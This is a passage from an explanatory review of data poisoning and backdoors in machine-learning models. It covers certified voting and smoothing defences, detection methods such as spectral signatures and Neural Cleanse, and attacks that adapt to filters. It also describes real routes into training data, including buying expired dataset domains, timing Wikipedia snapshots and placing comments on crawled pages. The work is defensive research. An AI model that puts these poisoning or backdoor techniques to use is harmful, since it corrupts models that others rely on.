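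Suppose 50 models vote on a photograph, with 32 votes for "stop sign" and 11 for the runner-up, "speed limit". An attacker who inserts one example changes the data of only one model. At worst, that model switches its vote from "stop sign" to "speed limit", which narrows the gap of 21 votes by two. Ten inserted examples can narrow the vote to 22 against 21 at most, so "stop sign" still wins, but an eleventh could reverse the result.

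Deleting an example also affects one part. Altering an example counts as two changes, because the old version may be in one part and the new version in another. A certificate of ten changes therefore covers any five altered examples.

The proof makes no assumption about how the attacker designs the poison or how the models learn. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that the proof also covers backdoors, provided that the trigger would not fool the models without poisoned training data. The certificate guarantees the same answer as the clean data would have given, which may be wrong.

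The table gives Levine and Feizi's results. The last column is the number of insertions or deletions at which half the test images still had a correct, certified prediction. The traffic signs are German and fall into 43 classes.

| Dataset | Models | Accuracy of one model (%) | Accuracy of the vote (%) | Certified changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 76.97 | 95.85 | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 49.54 | 93.36 | 509 |
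| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 56.39 | 70.16 | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 35.17 | 55.65 | 5 |
| Traffic signs | 50 | 73.94 | 89.20 | 20 |
| Traffic signs | 100 | 35.64 | 55.90 | 4 |

With k models, no certificate can exceed k/2, so a large certificate requires many models. Adding models leaves each one with less training data, which makes its vote less reliable. On MNIST, 20 images per model were enough for a useful vote. On CIFAR-10, increasing the number of models from 50 to 250 lowered both the accuracy and the certificate.

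Many of the clean-label attacks in the previous section altered 500 CIFAR-10 images, whereas a certificate of nine changes covers only four altered images. The vote might well withstand much larger attacks in practice, but the certificate doesn't prove that it would. The vote is also much less accurate than an ordinary ResNet-18, which classifies about 95% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, although Levine and Feizi used a different network.

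The certificates are much larger if the attacker can only flip labels. The images are then trustworthy, so every model can learn features from all of them without labels and needs the labels in its own part only for the last step. With 1,000 models on CIFAR-10, the vote was 89.02% accurate, and half the test images had predictions that were correct and certified against 392 flips, or 0.8% of the labels. On MNIST 1s and 7s, a special version of the method was 95.5% accurate and certified every correctly classified image against 5,952 flips among 13,007 labels. Presumably the images already form two clear groups, and the labels are needed only to identify which group is which.

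### Smoothing over labels

Randomised smoothing protects against flipped labels by flipping more labels at random. In principle, the defender flips each training label with probability q, trains a model and records its prediction, then repeats this many times and takes the majority answer. A few flips by an attacker are hard to distinguish from the random ones, so they can change the vote only slightly.

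Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing*, turned this into a certificate. With two classes, if a share p of the noisy training runs votes for the winner, r flips cannot change the result as long as

r ≤ −ln(4p(1 − p)) / (2(1 − 2q) · ln((1 − q)/q))

With p = 0.99, this certifies 19 flips when q = 0.4 and none when q = 0.1. More noise thus lets a given majority certify more flips, but it also makes a large majority harder to obtain because the models learn from worse labels.

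When q is small, p must be extremely close to 1. At q = 0.0001, certifying 23 flips by this formula requires p to be within 10⁻¹⁸⁴ of 1, which no one could establish by training models repeatedly. Rosenfeld and colleagues avoided this problem by using linear regression on fixed features as the classifier. Its prediction is a weighted sum of the training labels, so they could calculate a bound on p directly, without adding any noise. The certificate therefore comes from exact arithmetic, has no chance of failure, and takes about as much computation as ordinary prediction.

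On Dogfish, an attacker could change more than 99% of an undefended network's predictions by flipping at most 23 of the 1,800 training labels, chosen separately for each test image. The smoothed classifier had a certified accuracy of 81.3% against 23 flips. On CIFAR-10, its certified accuracy was 50% at 175 flips, fewer than half as many as the later voting method allowed.

The smoothed classifier's clean accuracy on MNIST 1s and 7s was 94.5%, compared with 99.1% for the undefended network. Levine and Feizi report that its clean accuracy on all ten digits stayed below 60%. Some of this loss comes from the restriction to linear regression, and the features used for the full MNIST were also simple.

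Voting and smoothing give lower bounds, so a prediction may survive more label flips than its certificate guarantees. The calculation described earlier from *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) gives the largest number of flips that can be guaranteed in the case it covers.

### The Lethal Dose Conjecture

Better defences might raise these figures, but there may be a limit to how far. In *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) conjectured that no defence can tolerate more than about N/n poisoned examples in a training set of N. Here n is the number of clean examples that the most data-efficient learner needs to predict a particular input correctly with reasonable reliability.

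The intuition is that n examples drawn from the set will then contain about one poisoned example on average, so the learner can no longer rely on getting a clean sample of the size it needs. "About" means up to a constant factor that does not depend on N or n, so the conjecture gives how the limit scales but not its exact value for a given dataset.

Partition and vote reaches this scale. If each part contains n examples, there are N/n parts, and the number of changes it can tolerate is roughly

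(N/n) · (lead in the vote share)/2

If the 50 models in the stop-sign example were each trained on 1,000 of 50,000 examples, the lead would be 21/50, or 0.42, and the formula would give 50 × 0.42/2 = 10.5. If the conjecture is true and the voting models learn as efficiently as possible from little data, no other defence can do better than voting by more than a constant factor.

Wang and colleagues proved the conjecture in three cases:

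- Inputs form k recognisable groups, and the learner only has to find out which label belongs to which group. It needs about k clean examples, and poisoning about N/k is enough to defeat any defence.
- There are m possible inputs with unrelated labels, so the learner has to memorise each one. It needs about m clean examples. Each input appears about N/m times in the training set, and an attacker who replaces those copies removes all the useful information about it.
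- Each of k classes follows a normal distribution with the same spread in every direction. The learner needs more examples, and tolerates proportionally less poison, when the input is almost equally far from the two nearest class centres.

They also give a more general argument, similar to Kearns and Li's two worlds. Suppose the correct answer for some input differs between two possible data distributions, but the probability of any event differs by at most δ. A learner needs at least about 1/δ examples to tell the distributions apart. An attacker can make data from one look exactly like data from the other by changing about δN of the N examples.

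The conjecture assumes a strong attacker who knows the distribution of the clean data, can delete examples as well as insert them, and can use the whole budget against one input. The proofs exclude learners that ignore the training labels, since a model that always answers "stop sign" is immune to poison but useless. Suya and colleagues argue that the conjecture can be far too pessimistic about an attacker who can only add examples and wants to lower overall accuracy. They also point out that n is usually unknown.

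Wang and colleagues tested this in practice by giving the voting models stronger data augmentation, which helps them learn from fewer images. At similar accuracy, the number of certified changes roughly doubled on CIFAR-10 and more than tripled on the traffic signs. This shows that data efficiency improves the voting defence, but not that every other defence has the same limit.

For a given task, n does not depend on the size of the training set, so the conjecture implies that the best possible defence can tolerate poison in a fixed fraction of the training set, 1/n, and the number of poisoned examples it can tolerate grows with the data. Ordinary training can fail with much less poison, so the conjecture is consistent with the near-constant poison counts that researchers have measured in language models, which a later section covers.

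## Can poisoned data be found and its effect removed?

Defenders can often remove poisoned data when the attack fits the assumptions behind their method, but not reliably otherwise. In one set of tests, data cleaning cut the success rate of backdoors from as high as 99.8% to about the rate seen in an unpoisoned model. Similar methods barely reduced the success rate of some newer clean-label backdoors.

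A defence can act on the training data, the training process, the finished model or the inputs the model later receives. The table lists the main examples in this order.

| When it acts | Method | What it assumes about the attack | Clean data needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | Relabelling by nearest neighbours | Wrong labels lie among correct ones | Small trusted validation set |
| Before final training | Spectral signatures | Poisoned examples share a strong feature | None, but a limit on the amount of poison |
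| Before training | Comparison with verified examples | Unknown poison resembles known poison | A few verified clean and poisoned examples |
| During training | Dropping isolated examples | Poisoned examples have unusual gradients | None |
| On the finished model | Trigger reconstruction | One small trigger works on all inputs, and most classes have none | Correctly labelled sample |
| On the finished model | Pruning and fine-tuning | Clean inputs barely use the backdoor's neurons, or retraining changes them | Clean data for testing and retraining |
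| At test time | Input filter | The trigger activates known neurons | Same as for trigger reconstruction |

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-Modal Large Language Models*, note that defences for finished models need full access to the model and a small clean dataset. Han and colleagues list defences that need anywhere from 100 to 10,000 clean CIFAR-10 images. They also cite a study in which five such defences failed when poison made up less than 1% of the supposedly clean set.

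### Relabelling by nearest neighbours

An attacker who chooses which labels to flip often picks examples far from the decision boundary, where most nearby examples still carry the correct label. Paudice, Muñoz-González and Lupu (2018), in *Label Sanitization against Label Flipping Poisoning Attacks*, used this to repair the labels:

1. Find the k training examples nearest to each example.
2. Find the most common label among these neighbours and the share of them that carry it.
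3. If this share is at least η, give the example that label. Otherwise leave it alone.

The main tests used an η of 0.5. With two classes, at least half of an example's neighbours always share the most common label, so every example takes that label whatever its own was. Higher values of η changed fewer labels and gave less protection.

They tested the method on medical records of breast tumours, MNIST images of 1s and 7s, and spam, with 100 training examples each. The attacker knew the training data and flipped one label at a time, always the one that raised the error most. Flipping 20% of the labels multiplied a linear classifier's average error by 2.8, 6.0 and 4.5 respectively. Relabelling brought the error back to about its pre-attack level on the tumour and spam data and slightly above it on MNIST. Without an attack, relabelling raised the error slightly, probably because it changed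 some correct labels.

The defender also had 100 trusted examples for choosing k, as many as were in the whole training set. The defender could have trained on those examples instead, so the test is weak evidence of how well the method works when trusted data are scarce. The attack was also not designed to get around the defence. If an attacker flips most of the labels in one small region, the wrong labels become the majority there and the method changes the remaining right ones to match. Paudice and colleagues left such coordinated attacks to future work.

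A later method, Deep k-NN, compares examples by their features in a neural network instead of their raw inputs. This helps against clean-label attacks, because a poisoned image whose features resemble another class will have a different label from its neighbours.

### Spectral signatures

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, looked for the trace that a trigger leaves in a network's features. Their method trains the network twice:

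1. Train it on the suspect data.
2. For each class, collect the features of all examples with that label and subtract their average.
3. Find the direction v in which these features vary most.
4. Score each example by its squared distance from the average along v.
5. Remove the highest-scoring examples from every class and retrain from scratch.

The method relies on the covariance matrix Σ, which records how much the features vary in each direction. Suppose a share ε of a class's examples is poisoned, and let Δ be the difference between the average features of the clean and poisoned examples. Then

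Σ = (1 − ε)Σ_clean + εΣ_poison + ε(1 − ε)ΔΔᵀ

The first two terms describe the spread within each group. The last term adds a variance of ε(1 − ε)‖Δ‖² along the line between the two averages and none in directions perpendicular to it.

For example, suppose ε is 0.1, both groups have a variance of 1 in every direction, and their averages lie 10 units apart. The variance is 1 + 0.1 × 0.9 × 100 = 10 along the line between the averages and 1 in every direction at right angles to it, so v follows that line. The overall average lies 1 unit from the clean average and 9 from the poisoned one, so the average score is 1² + 1 = 2 for clean examples and 9² + 1 = 82 for poisoned ones.

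But the clean images might vary more in some other direction, for instance because the class mixes close-ups with distant shots. If the variance in that direction were 16, v would point that way instead, and the scores would not separate the two groups.

Tran and colleagues proved that the method separates the groups almost completely if

‖Δ‖² ≥ 6σ²/ε

where σ² is an upper limit on the variance within either group in any direction. The required distance is 7.7σ when 10% of the class is poisoned and 24.5σ when 1% is, so the guarantee is harder to meet when poison is rare.

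They tested the method on CIFAR-10 by adding 250 or 500 mislabelled images with a small trigger to a class of 5,000. In their eight main attacks with 250 images, the method removed all the poison in four and left between 7 and 57 poisoned images in the other four. With 500 images, it never left more than seven. After retraining, the network assigned triggered images to the target class at a rate within one percentage point of an unpoisoned network's. The poison that survived came from the attacks with the lowest success rates, probably because a network that has barely learned the trigger doesn't give the poisoned images distinctive features.

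This method removes clean examples by design. In every class, it removes 1.5 times the largest number of poisoned examples the defender expects. With 250 poisoned images, it removes 375 images from each of ten classes, so at least 93% of the 3,750 removed images are clean. It would remove just as many from an unpoisoned dataset. Clean accuracy still stayed at about 92 to 93%.

The method did much worse on the clean-label attack of Saha and colleagues, which keeps the trigger out of the training data. They ran the defence on only the poisoned class and set it to flag 135 images, although only 100 were poisoned. For most pairs of classes it found none of the poisoned images, and in the best case it found almost half. The poisoned images' features lay close to those of clean images in the target class, so Δ was small.

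Researchers still use spectral signatures. *SCRUB-FL* (2026) uses them to pick out suspect examples, and *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applies them to models of program code.

### Starting from known poison

SAGE, the 2026 method of Han and colleagues, starts from a few images that an expert has confirmed as clean or poisoned. It first trains a feature network on CIFAR-100, a separate dataset of 100 classes, so that images of the same class have similar features. It then compares every image in the suspect dataset with the verified ones and estimates the probability that it is poisoned as

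Σ gⱼ · exp(τ · simⱼ) / Σ exp(τ · simⱼ)

Both sums run over the verified images. The similarity simⱼ is the cosine of the angle between the two images' features, gⱼ is 1 for verified poison and 0 for verified clean images, and τ controls how much more weight the most similar images get. SAGE removes an image if the result is at least 0.5. It doesn't train on the verified images, so it can't overfit to them.

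In the main CIFAR-10 tests, the verified set contained 20 clean images, two from each class, and two poisoned ones. Against three targeted clean-label attacks, SAGE found at least 480 of the 500 poisoned images on average, and the attacks then succeeded in at most 5% of trials. It removed 1.5 to 2% of the dataset, and 35 to 51% of the removed images were clean. On TinyImageNet, it found about half the poisoned images and cut the attack success rate from 30% to 10% over 20 trials.

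Han and colleagues also compared SAGE with four other defences on clean-label backdoors. Activation clustering splits each class's features into two groups and removes the smaller one. SPECTRE modifies spectral signatures by using estimates of the mean and covariance that are less affected by poison. Confusion training adds randomly mislabelled clean images so that the model can fit only the poison, and FLARE combines features from all the network's layers. The table gives the attack success rate after each defence, in per cent.

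| Attack | No defence | SAGE | Activation clustering | SPECTRE | Confusion training | FLARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narcissus | 91 | 13 | 4 | 12 | 10 | 5 |
| Wicked Oddities, BadNets trigger | 90 | 27 | 89 | 90 | 81 | 7 |
| Wicked Oddities, blended trigger | 94 | 46 | 94 | 56 | 57 | 10 |
| Wicked Oddities, SIG trigger | 94 | 34 | 94 | 76 | 76 | 7 |

FLARE achieved its low figures but reduced clean accuracy to between 46 and 55%, while SAGE kept it above 92%. Activation clustering worked best on Narcissus and had almost no effect on the other three attacks, so testing a defence on a single attack can be misleading.

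This comparison comes from the paper that introduced SAGE, and some of the paper's other results are hard to explain by data cleaning. In one test against the gradient matching attack, Deep k-NN removed about 205 of 50,000 images, only 19 of them poisoned, yet the attack success rate fell from 75 to 10% and clean accuracy fell from 94.9 to 89.7%. Removing 0.4% of the images should barely affect accuracy, and SAGE's accuracy fell by about the same amount in the same test. The defended networks may therefore have been trained under different conditions from the undefended one, which could also have weakened the attack.

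Finding the first two poisoned images could also take a lot of work. If 1% of the images are poisoned and inspectors miss 86% of them, as in the annotator study that Han and colleagues cite, finding two takes about 1,400 inspections on average. An investigation after a successful attack might find them faster. The verified clean images also have to cover every class. When Han and colleagues chose them at random, SAGE removed about 1,500 to 2,200 clean images and needed about five poisoned examples to find most of the other poisoned images.

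Han and colleagues did not test what happens if an image verified as clean is poisoned, or whether the features work on data such as medical images. They also did not test the method against an attacker who makes the poisoned images less similar to each other, though they recognise that this threatens its central assumption.

### Defences during training

A defender can also limit the influence of suspicious examples during training. *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (2022) lists several ways to do this, such as stronger data augmentation, limits on gradient size, and methods that detect a backdoor early in training and then reverse its effect. It also includes the voting and smoothing methods from the previous section, which come with proofs.

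EPIC drops training examples whose gradients are isolated from the rest, on the assumption that these are the poisoned ones. When Han and colleagues tested it against the gradient matching attack, it discarded about 40% of CIFAR-10 but caught only some 60 of the 500 poisoned images. Discarding 40% at random would have caught about 200. The assumption was wrong for this attack because gradient matching gives many poisoned images gradients that point in a similar direction.

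### Reconstructing the trigger

A developer who downloads a finished model may never see its training data. Wang, Yao and colleagues, in *Neural Cleanse* (2019), proposed checking such a model by searching for a backdoor trigger. If the model has a backdoor, adding a small pattern to any image should be enough to make the model assign it to the attacker's target class, whereas getting all images assigned to an ordinary class should take a much larger change.

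The method treats each class in turn as the possible target. It looks for a pattern P and a mask m, which says how strongly P covers each pixel. A mask value of 0 leaves the pixel alone, and 1 replaces it completely:

new pixel = (1 − m) · old pixel + m · P

The search minimises the loss for the suspected target class plus λ times the sum of the mask values. The first term pushes the model to assign images with the pattern to that class, and the second keeps the pattern small. Wang and colleagues adjusted λ so that adding the pattern to clean images made the model assign more than 99% of them to the class.

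They then looked for a class with an unusually small mask. Suppose the median mask size is 60 pixels, the median distance from 60 is 10 pixels, and one class needs a mask of only 12 pixels. Its anomaly index is (60 − 12)/(1.4826 × 10) = 3.2, where 1.4826 is a standard scaling factor. The method flags small masks with an index above 2.

Wang and colleagues tested six backdoored models and their clean counterparts. The index was above 3 for every backdoored model and below 2 for every clean one. The method also identified the right target class each time, but it wrongly flagged other classes too, including 23 in a face recognition model with 1,283 classes. Checking every class of that model took 5.2 hours. A faster version took 1.3 hours and wrongly flagged nine classes.

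The reconstructed patterns were often incomplete. For four of the models, they appeared in the same place as the real trigger, but one covered the equivalent of only 171 pixels instead of 576. For the other two, they appeared elsewhere and were less than a sixth of the real trigger's size. They still worked and activated the same neurons as the real trigger.

The test used conditions that suit the method. The triggers were visible and worked on every class, each model had a single target class, and at least 10% of the training data was poisoned in the four models that Wang and colleagues trained themselves. A faint pattern across the whole image may not produce a small mask. The BadNets attack that made the model classify each digit as the next one up targeted every class, so none would necessarily stand out. *Pick your Poison* (2023) reports that the search can get stuck and miss the small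 patches it was designed to find.

### Pruning and fine-tuning

Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018), in *Fine-Pruning*, tried to remove backdoors without first finding the trigger. They ran clean inputs through the network and removed the least active neurons from its last convolutional layer until clean accuracy had fallen by about 4%. Neurons that respond only to the trigger should be among the first removed.

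The other approach is fine-tuning, a short period of further training on clean data. It can fail because a neuron that clean inputs never activate has a gradient of zero, so the training leaves its weights unchanged. Liu and colleagues therefore pruned the network first and then fine-tuned it. The table shows the attack success rates in per cent.

| Task | No defence | Pruning | Fine-tuning | Both |
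|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face recognition | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Spoken digits | 77 | 13 | 43.5 | 2 |
| Traffic signs | 99.1 | 35 | 92.1 | 28.8 |

The combination lowered clean accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points. The traffic-sign figures are less comparable because any wrong answer counted as a success in that attack, and the figures measure the share of clean accuracy lost when the trigger is present.

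Liu and colleagues also designed an attack against pruning. Their attacker controls the training and makes the same neurons handle both clean inputs and the trigger, so the defender can't remove the backdoor without also damaging the model. On spoken digits, pruning then gave the same protection as before only when it reduced accuracy by 55%. Fine-tuning works better against this attack because clean data activate the shared neurons. Pruning combined with fine-tuning reduced the attack's success rate to 0% on faces and spoken digits and to 36.6% on traffic signs.

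An attacker who only supplies data can't train the network this way. But fine-pruning isn't guaranteed to work even against simpler attacks. Wang and colleagues found that it quickly lowered the accuracy of their traffic-sign model.

### Filtering inputs at test time

If a model is already in use, its operator can try to block triggered inputs while repairing it. Wang and colleagues proposed using the reconstructed trigger to find the neurons behind the backdoor, then rejecting inputs that activate them strongly. In their six models, images with the real trigger activated these neurons four to twelve times as strongly as clean images did. The filter offers no protection if the reconstructed trigger doesn't activate the right neurons.

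### Attackers who adapt

Most of these tests used attacks designed without the defence in mind. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, studied attackers who expect the data to be filtered. They considered five common filters, which remove examples that lie far from their class average or nearest neighbours, have a high training loss, or otherwise deviate from the bulk of the data.

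Attacks designed to evade these filters succeeded where earlier ones had failed. With three poisoned examples per 100 clean ones, the new attacks raised a linear SVM's error from 3% to 24% on the Enron spam data and from 12% to 29% on the IMDB film reviews.

In general, these filters can miss poisoned data because they check examples one at a time, while an attacker can coordinate many of them. Each poisoned example can look normal and still push the model in the same direction as the others. The filter also learns what is normal from data that include the poison. Such filters suit accidental errors, which usually don't push the model in a consistent direction.

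Koh and colleagues assumed an attacker who knows the clean training data, the test data and the victim's training procedure. They argue that a defence should withstand such an attacker because defenders can't count on secrecy. Their results concern attacks on the overall accuracy of linear classifiers, so they don't show that every filter for backdoors in deep networks will fail.

### Triggers that look like real features

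Khaddaj and colleagues argued that triggers cannot be distinguished from legitimate features without assumptions about the data or the attack. Even a perfect search for triggers would face this problem. In *Pick your Poison*, for example, Neural Cleanse examined the unpoisoned airplane class of a CIFAR-10 model and reconstructed a "trigger" that looked like a real airplane.

One response is to treat the distinction as unimportant. Wang and colleagues argue that the classes they wrongly flagged were easier to attack than others, so the warning was useful, and report that they could repair all flagged classes without harming the model's normal performance. This repair works when the flagged pattern is a small sticker that should not affect the answer, but not when it is an airplane, which the model needs to recognise.

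The other approach is to use more information. SAGE asks an expert to confirm some poisoned examples. Tran and colleagues instead assume that the features of poisoned examples differ more from those of clean examples than clean examples' features differ from each other.

### What a passed or failed check means

Suppose one in 100 models from some source has a backdoor, and a check flags 90% of backdoored models and 5% of clean ones. A flagged model then has only about a 15% chance of being backdoored. The developer should then test the reconstructed trigger on new images, look for a shared pattern in the flagged training examples, or retrain without those examples to see whether the behaviour disappears.

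A model that passes the check has about a 0.1% chance of having a backdoor, down from 1%. This holds only for the kinds of attack on which the developer measured the check's 90% detection rate. If an attacker has adapted so that the check catches only 10% of backdoored models, a pass lowers the probability only from 1% to 0.95%.

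## Could an attacker reach real training data?

An attacker could reach some real training data, especially datasets collected from the public web. Researchers found that controlling 0.01% of the images in either of two popular datasets would have cost at most $60 a year. The evidence that anyone has done serious damage this way is much weaker. It consists of a few incidents, most of them reported without details, and some protest campaigns with no measured effect on a deployed model.

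### How much access outsiders have

*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry. Of these, 71.6% said third parties had no access to their training data, and 6.6% said the data was publicly accessible. Only 4.7% of respondents also let third parties submit inputs to the finished model, which a backdoor attack requires.

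Restricting access to a dataset doesn't help if someone tampered with the data before the company collected it. Among respondents who kept their training data closed, 47.1% used no public data, but about 17% got more than half of their data from public sources.

The survey also shows that many poisoning experiments are far from practice. Of 17 poisoning papers that Grosse and colleagues compared with their results, 13 let the attacker alter 10 to 30% of the training data, and only one assumed less. Fewer than 11% of respondents took that share of their data from public sources, and most of those who answered took either less or much more. Even the public share overstates how much data an attacker could alter, because no single attacker controls all the public sources a company uses. Results with very little poison, such as the face recognition backdoor that needed 57 images, are therefore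 more relevant to practice than those with 20%.

### Feedback, labels and shared samples

Some systems learn from their users, who can include attackers. The early attacks on SpamBayes were experiments, but spammers have also tried to mislead filters in use. Elie Bursztein, who led anti-abuse research at Google, wrote in *Attacks against machine learning* (2018) that between late November 2017 and early 2018, spammers made at least four large attempts to skew Gmail's filter by reporting huge numbers of spam emails as legitimate. He gave no figure for any damage.

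*Machine Learning Security Against Data Poisoning* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2024) cites two other incidents as poisoning. In one, Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which was designed to learn from conversations, picked up offensive statements from its users. In the other, extremists labelled pictures of portable ovens on wheels as Jewish baby strollers so that Google's image search would return them for that phrase. The second case is weaker evidence, because a search engine can match a query to a false caption without training a model on it.

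People who label data can also sabotage it. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, asked 139 practitioners whether anyone had ever circumvented their AI systems. Only two described poisoning, and one of them was vague. The other said that a partner company's employees, who felt threatened by automation, were stalling or sabotaging the labelling work and harming the models. These workers could flip labels but presumably not alter inputs. The survey was anonymous, so nobody can check the account, and the numbers of wrong labels were not reported.

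Malware detectors learn partly from shared platforms such as VirusTotal, which accept files from outsiders. One respondent to the 2022 survey described how a badly configured filter made one family of malware so common in the data that the new model performed worse than the previous one. This looked like poisoning through a shared platform, so a drop in accuracy alone is poor evidence of an attack.

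Companies seem to worry about poisoning more than they experience it. In *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (Kumar et al., 2020), ten of 28 organisations named poisoning as the attack on machine learning that would affect them most, perhaps because Tay was so well known. Only six of the 28 were ready to assign staff to the security of machine learning. In the 2022 survey, the most common reason for dismissing poisoning was that outsiders couldn't access the data.

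### Expired domains

Datasets with hundreds of millions of images are expensive to store and raise copyright and privacy problems, so their maintainers often publish only a list of web addresses with a caption for each image. Users download the images themselves, and the images may have changed since the list was made. If the owner of a website lets its domain name expire, someone else can buy the name and supply different images to everyone who downloads the dataset later. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues call this split-view poisoning in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023).

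They measured how much of ten datasets an attacker could have controlled in this way, and the table shows four of them. LAION-400M and COYO-700M are large collections of captioned images, CC-3M is a smaller one, and PubFig contains pictures of well-known people labelled with their names.

| Dataset | Images (millions) | Share on expired domains | Share an attacker could control for $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
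| LAION-400M (2021) | 408 | 0.71% | at least 0.05% |
| COYO-700M (2022) | 747 | 1.51% | at least 0.10% |
| CC-3M (2018) | 3.3 | 1.04% | at least 0.08% |
| PubFig (2010) | 0.06 | 6.48% | at least 0.32% |

The $60 figure is for 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M, which is about 41,000 or 75,000 images respectively. Older datasets tend to be more exposed because more of their domains have expired, but new ones are vulnerable too. An attacker with $1,000 could have controlled 0.1% of COYO-700M on the day it came out, because some domains had expired during the nearly one year its maintainers took to collect it.

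This attacker can replace images but not captions. The effect can still resemble label flipping, because a picture of one thing now appears under a caption that describes another. To test the attack, Carlini and colleagues replaced 1,000 images in their own copy of LAION-400M, choosing only images hosted on domains that someone could have bought for $1,000 in total. They then trained a model that classifies images by matching them with text. The replaced images made up only 0.00025% of the dataset, but the model misclassified a chosen image in 60% of cases. In another test, the attack made a safety filter flag a chosen image as explicit more than 90% of the time.

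The attack affects only people who download the images after the attacker has bought the domain. Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains per dataset and logged the requests, without supplying any images. Each month, they counted at least 10 downloads of LAION-400M and at least 29 of CC-3M.

Carlini and colleagues also looked for signs that someone had already used this method, and found none. In CC-3M, one domain had a new owner and different images, but the owner was only showing advertisements. They searched LAION-400M less thoroughly, examining a sample of a few thousand of the more than four million domains that hosted a changed image, so they could have missed a small attack. In a talk with the same title as the paper, Carlini (2023) contrasted some 6,000 papers on adversarial machine learning with the near absence of "real" attacks.

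### What the maintainers changed

Carlini and colleagues told the maintainers of all ten datasets about the problem and suggested publishing a cryptographic hash of each image. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and in practice any change to the file changes the code. A user can then discard every image whose hash doesn't match the published one. Six datasets, including LAION-400M and CC-3M, now provide these hashes, and the most popular download tool has an option to check them.

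The protection is incomplete because users have to turn the check on, and three large datasets released after the paper first appeared came without hashes. COYO-700M has a different kind of code that tolerates small changes to an image, which an attacker can exploit.

Strict checking also discards many harmless images, because websites often resize or recompress their pictures. Of the 3.3 million images in CC-3M, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched the originals exactly. A user who insisted on a match would have lost 62% of the images still available, which may discourage people from using the check.

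### Wikipedia snapshots

Volunteers remove most vandalism from Wikipedia quickly, often within minutes. But developers usually train on snapshots of the whole encyclopedia, which Wikipedia produced twice a month at the time of the study. If a snapshot captures a false edit just before a volunteer removes it, the edit stays in that snapshot permanently.

Carlini and colleagues found that Wikipedia's snapshot schedule was regular enough for an attacker to predict roughly when the snapshot would reach a given article. About 32% of the corrections they studied took more than an hour. From these figures, they estimated that an attacker could get false edits into 6.5% of English Wikipedia articles. For other languages, the estimate ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%.

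Carlini and colleagues calculated these figures from past edits and made no edits themselves. The calculation leaves out limits on how fast one person can edit and bans on suspicious accounts, and they consider poisoning on this scale unlikely. They suggested taking the snapshot in random order, or holding it back so that volunteers have time to correct it. A delay of one day instead of five minutes would raise the share of bad edits caught from 50% to 90%. Wikimedia, which runs Wikipedia, acknowledged the weakness, but the paper reports no change to the process.

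How much poisoning Wikipedia matters depends on its share of the dataset. Wikipedia supplied more than 75% of the words used to train BERT, a language model from 2018, but only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, a recent collection. Poisoning 6.5% of the Wikipedia documents in Dolma 3 would affect about 0.004% of all its documents.

### Comments on crawled pages

Most text used to train language models comes from large crawls of the web. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often a comment posted on someone else's website would end up in such a dataset. They multiplied three probabilities:

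- 3.4% of 181,857 crawled pages had a comment section.
- 71.9% of the comments survived when software extracted the text from the page.
- 5.5% of the resulting documents passed the filters that developers use to remove poor text.

The product is 0.13%, about twice Wikipedia's share of Dolma 3. Advertisements also let outsiders put text on many websites, but they didn't work because the crawler's copy of a page doesn't contain them.

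Graf and colleagues simulated the attack by replacing existing comments in saved pages, without posting anything online. The estimate counts every page with a comment section as open to the attacker. On real websites, moderators and spam filters would remove some of the comments, and some sites would require an account. The 0.13% estimate is therefore probably too high for a large campaign of similar comments.

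### Campaigns to spoil training data

Some artists now try to poison training data in protest, using Nightshade, a tool that makes faint changes to images so that image generators trained on them learn the wrong thing. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that people downloaded it 250,000 times in the first five days after its release. In experiments by Nightshade's developers, fewer than 100 altered images could corrupt an image generator's response to a particular prompt. Later studies found that such protection weakens when model developers adapt their training or simply enlarge the images. The download count shows that many artists wanted the tool, but it doesn't measure how many altered images reached a training set or whether they harmed a commercial model.

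Other campaigns target text and code. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* describes activists who hope to make future models too unreliable to use, but reports no measured effect. Zhang and colleagues followed the output of three tools, Poison Fountain, Nepenthes and Iocaine. Poison Fountain, a service launched in December 2025, generates text and code with deliberate errors that website owners can serve to crawlers. Nepenthes and Iocaine trap crawlers in endless pages of generated text, mainly to waste their time.

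Some of this material has reached public datasets. Between January and June 2026, Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, stored 564 different documents from three websites that activists had disclosed on Reddit. Only 14 came from Poison Fountain. Zhang and colleagues searched more than 443 million documents in FineWeb, a dataset for training language models, and found one page generated by Nepenthes.

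Filtering removed some kinds of poison much better than others. Human reviewers found errors in 66.5% of a sample of Poison Fountain's code, yet 93.6% of the code passed a standard set of filters, compared with 95.0% of ordinary code. The filters check the code's form but not whether it works. However, the training dataset takes its code from public repositories, so an attacker would first have to get the poisoned code into them. Between 0.1% and 50.8% of Poison Fountain's text passed, depending on the filters.

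Zhang and colleagues did not train any models on the material, so their study can't show whether it does harm. The amounts found so far are tiny, and the errors cover many unrelated subjects, so they may act more like random label flips than a coordinated attack. A campaign that repeated one false claim or one trigger would be a greater concern.

ExecutiveGov, a US news site about government, cites reports that the Pravda network, a pro-Russian group of websites, tried to influence chatbots and that popular chatbots have cited its pages. These citations don't prove data poisoning, because a chatbot that searches the web can cite a page that wasn't in its training data.

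### Legal duties and official guidance

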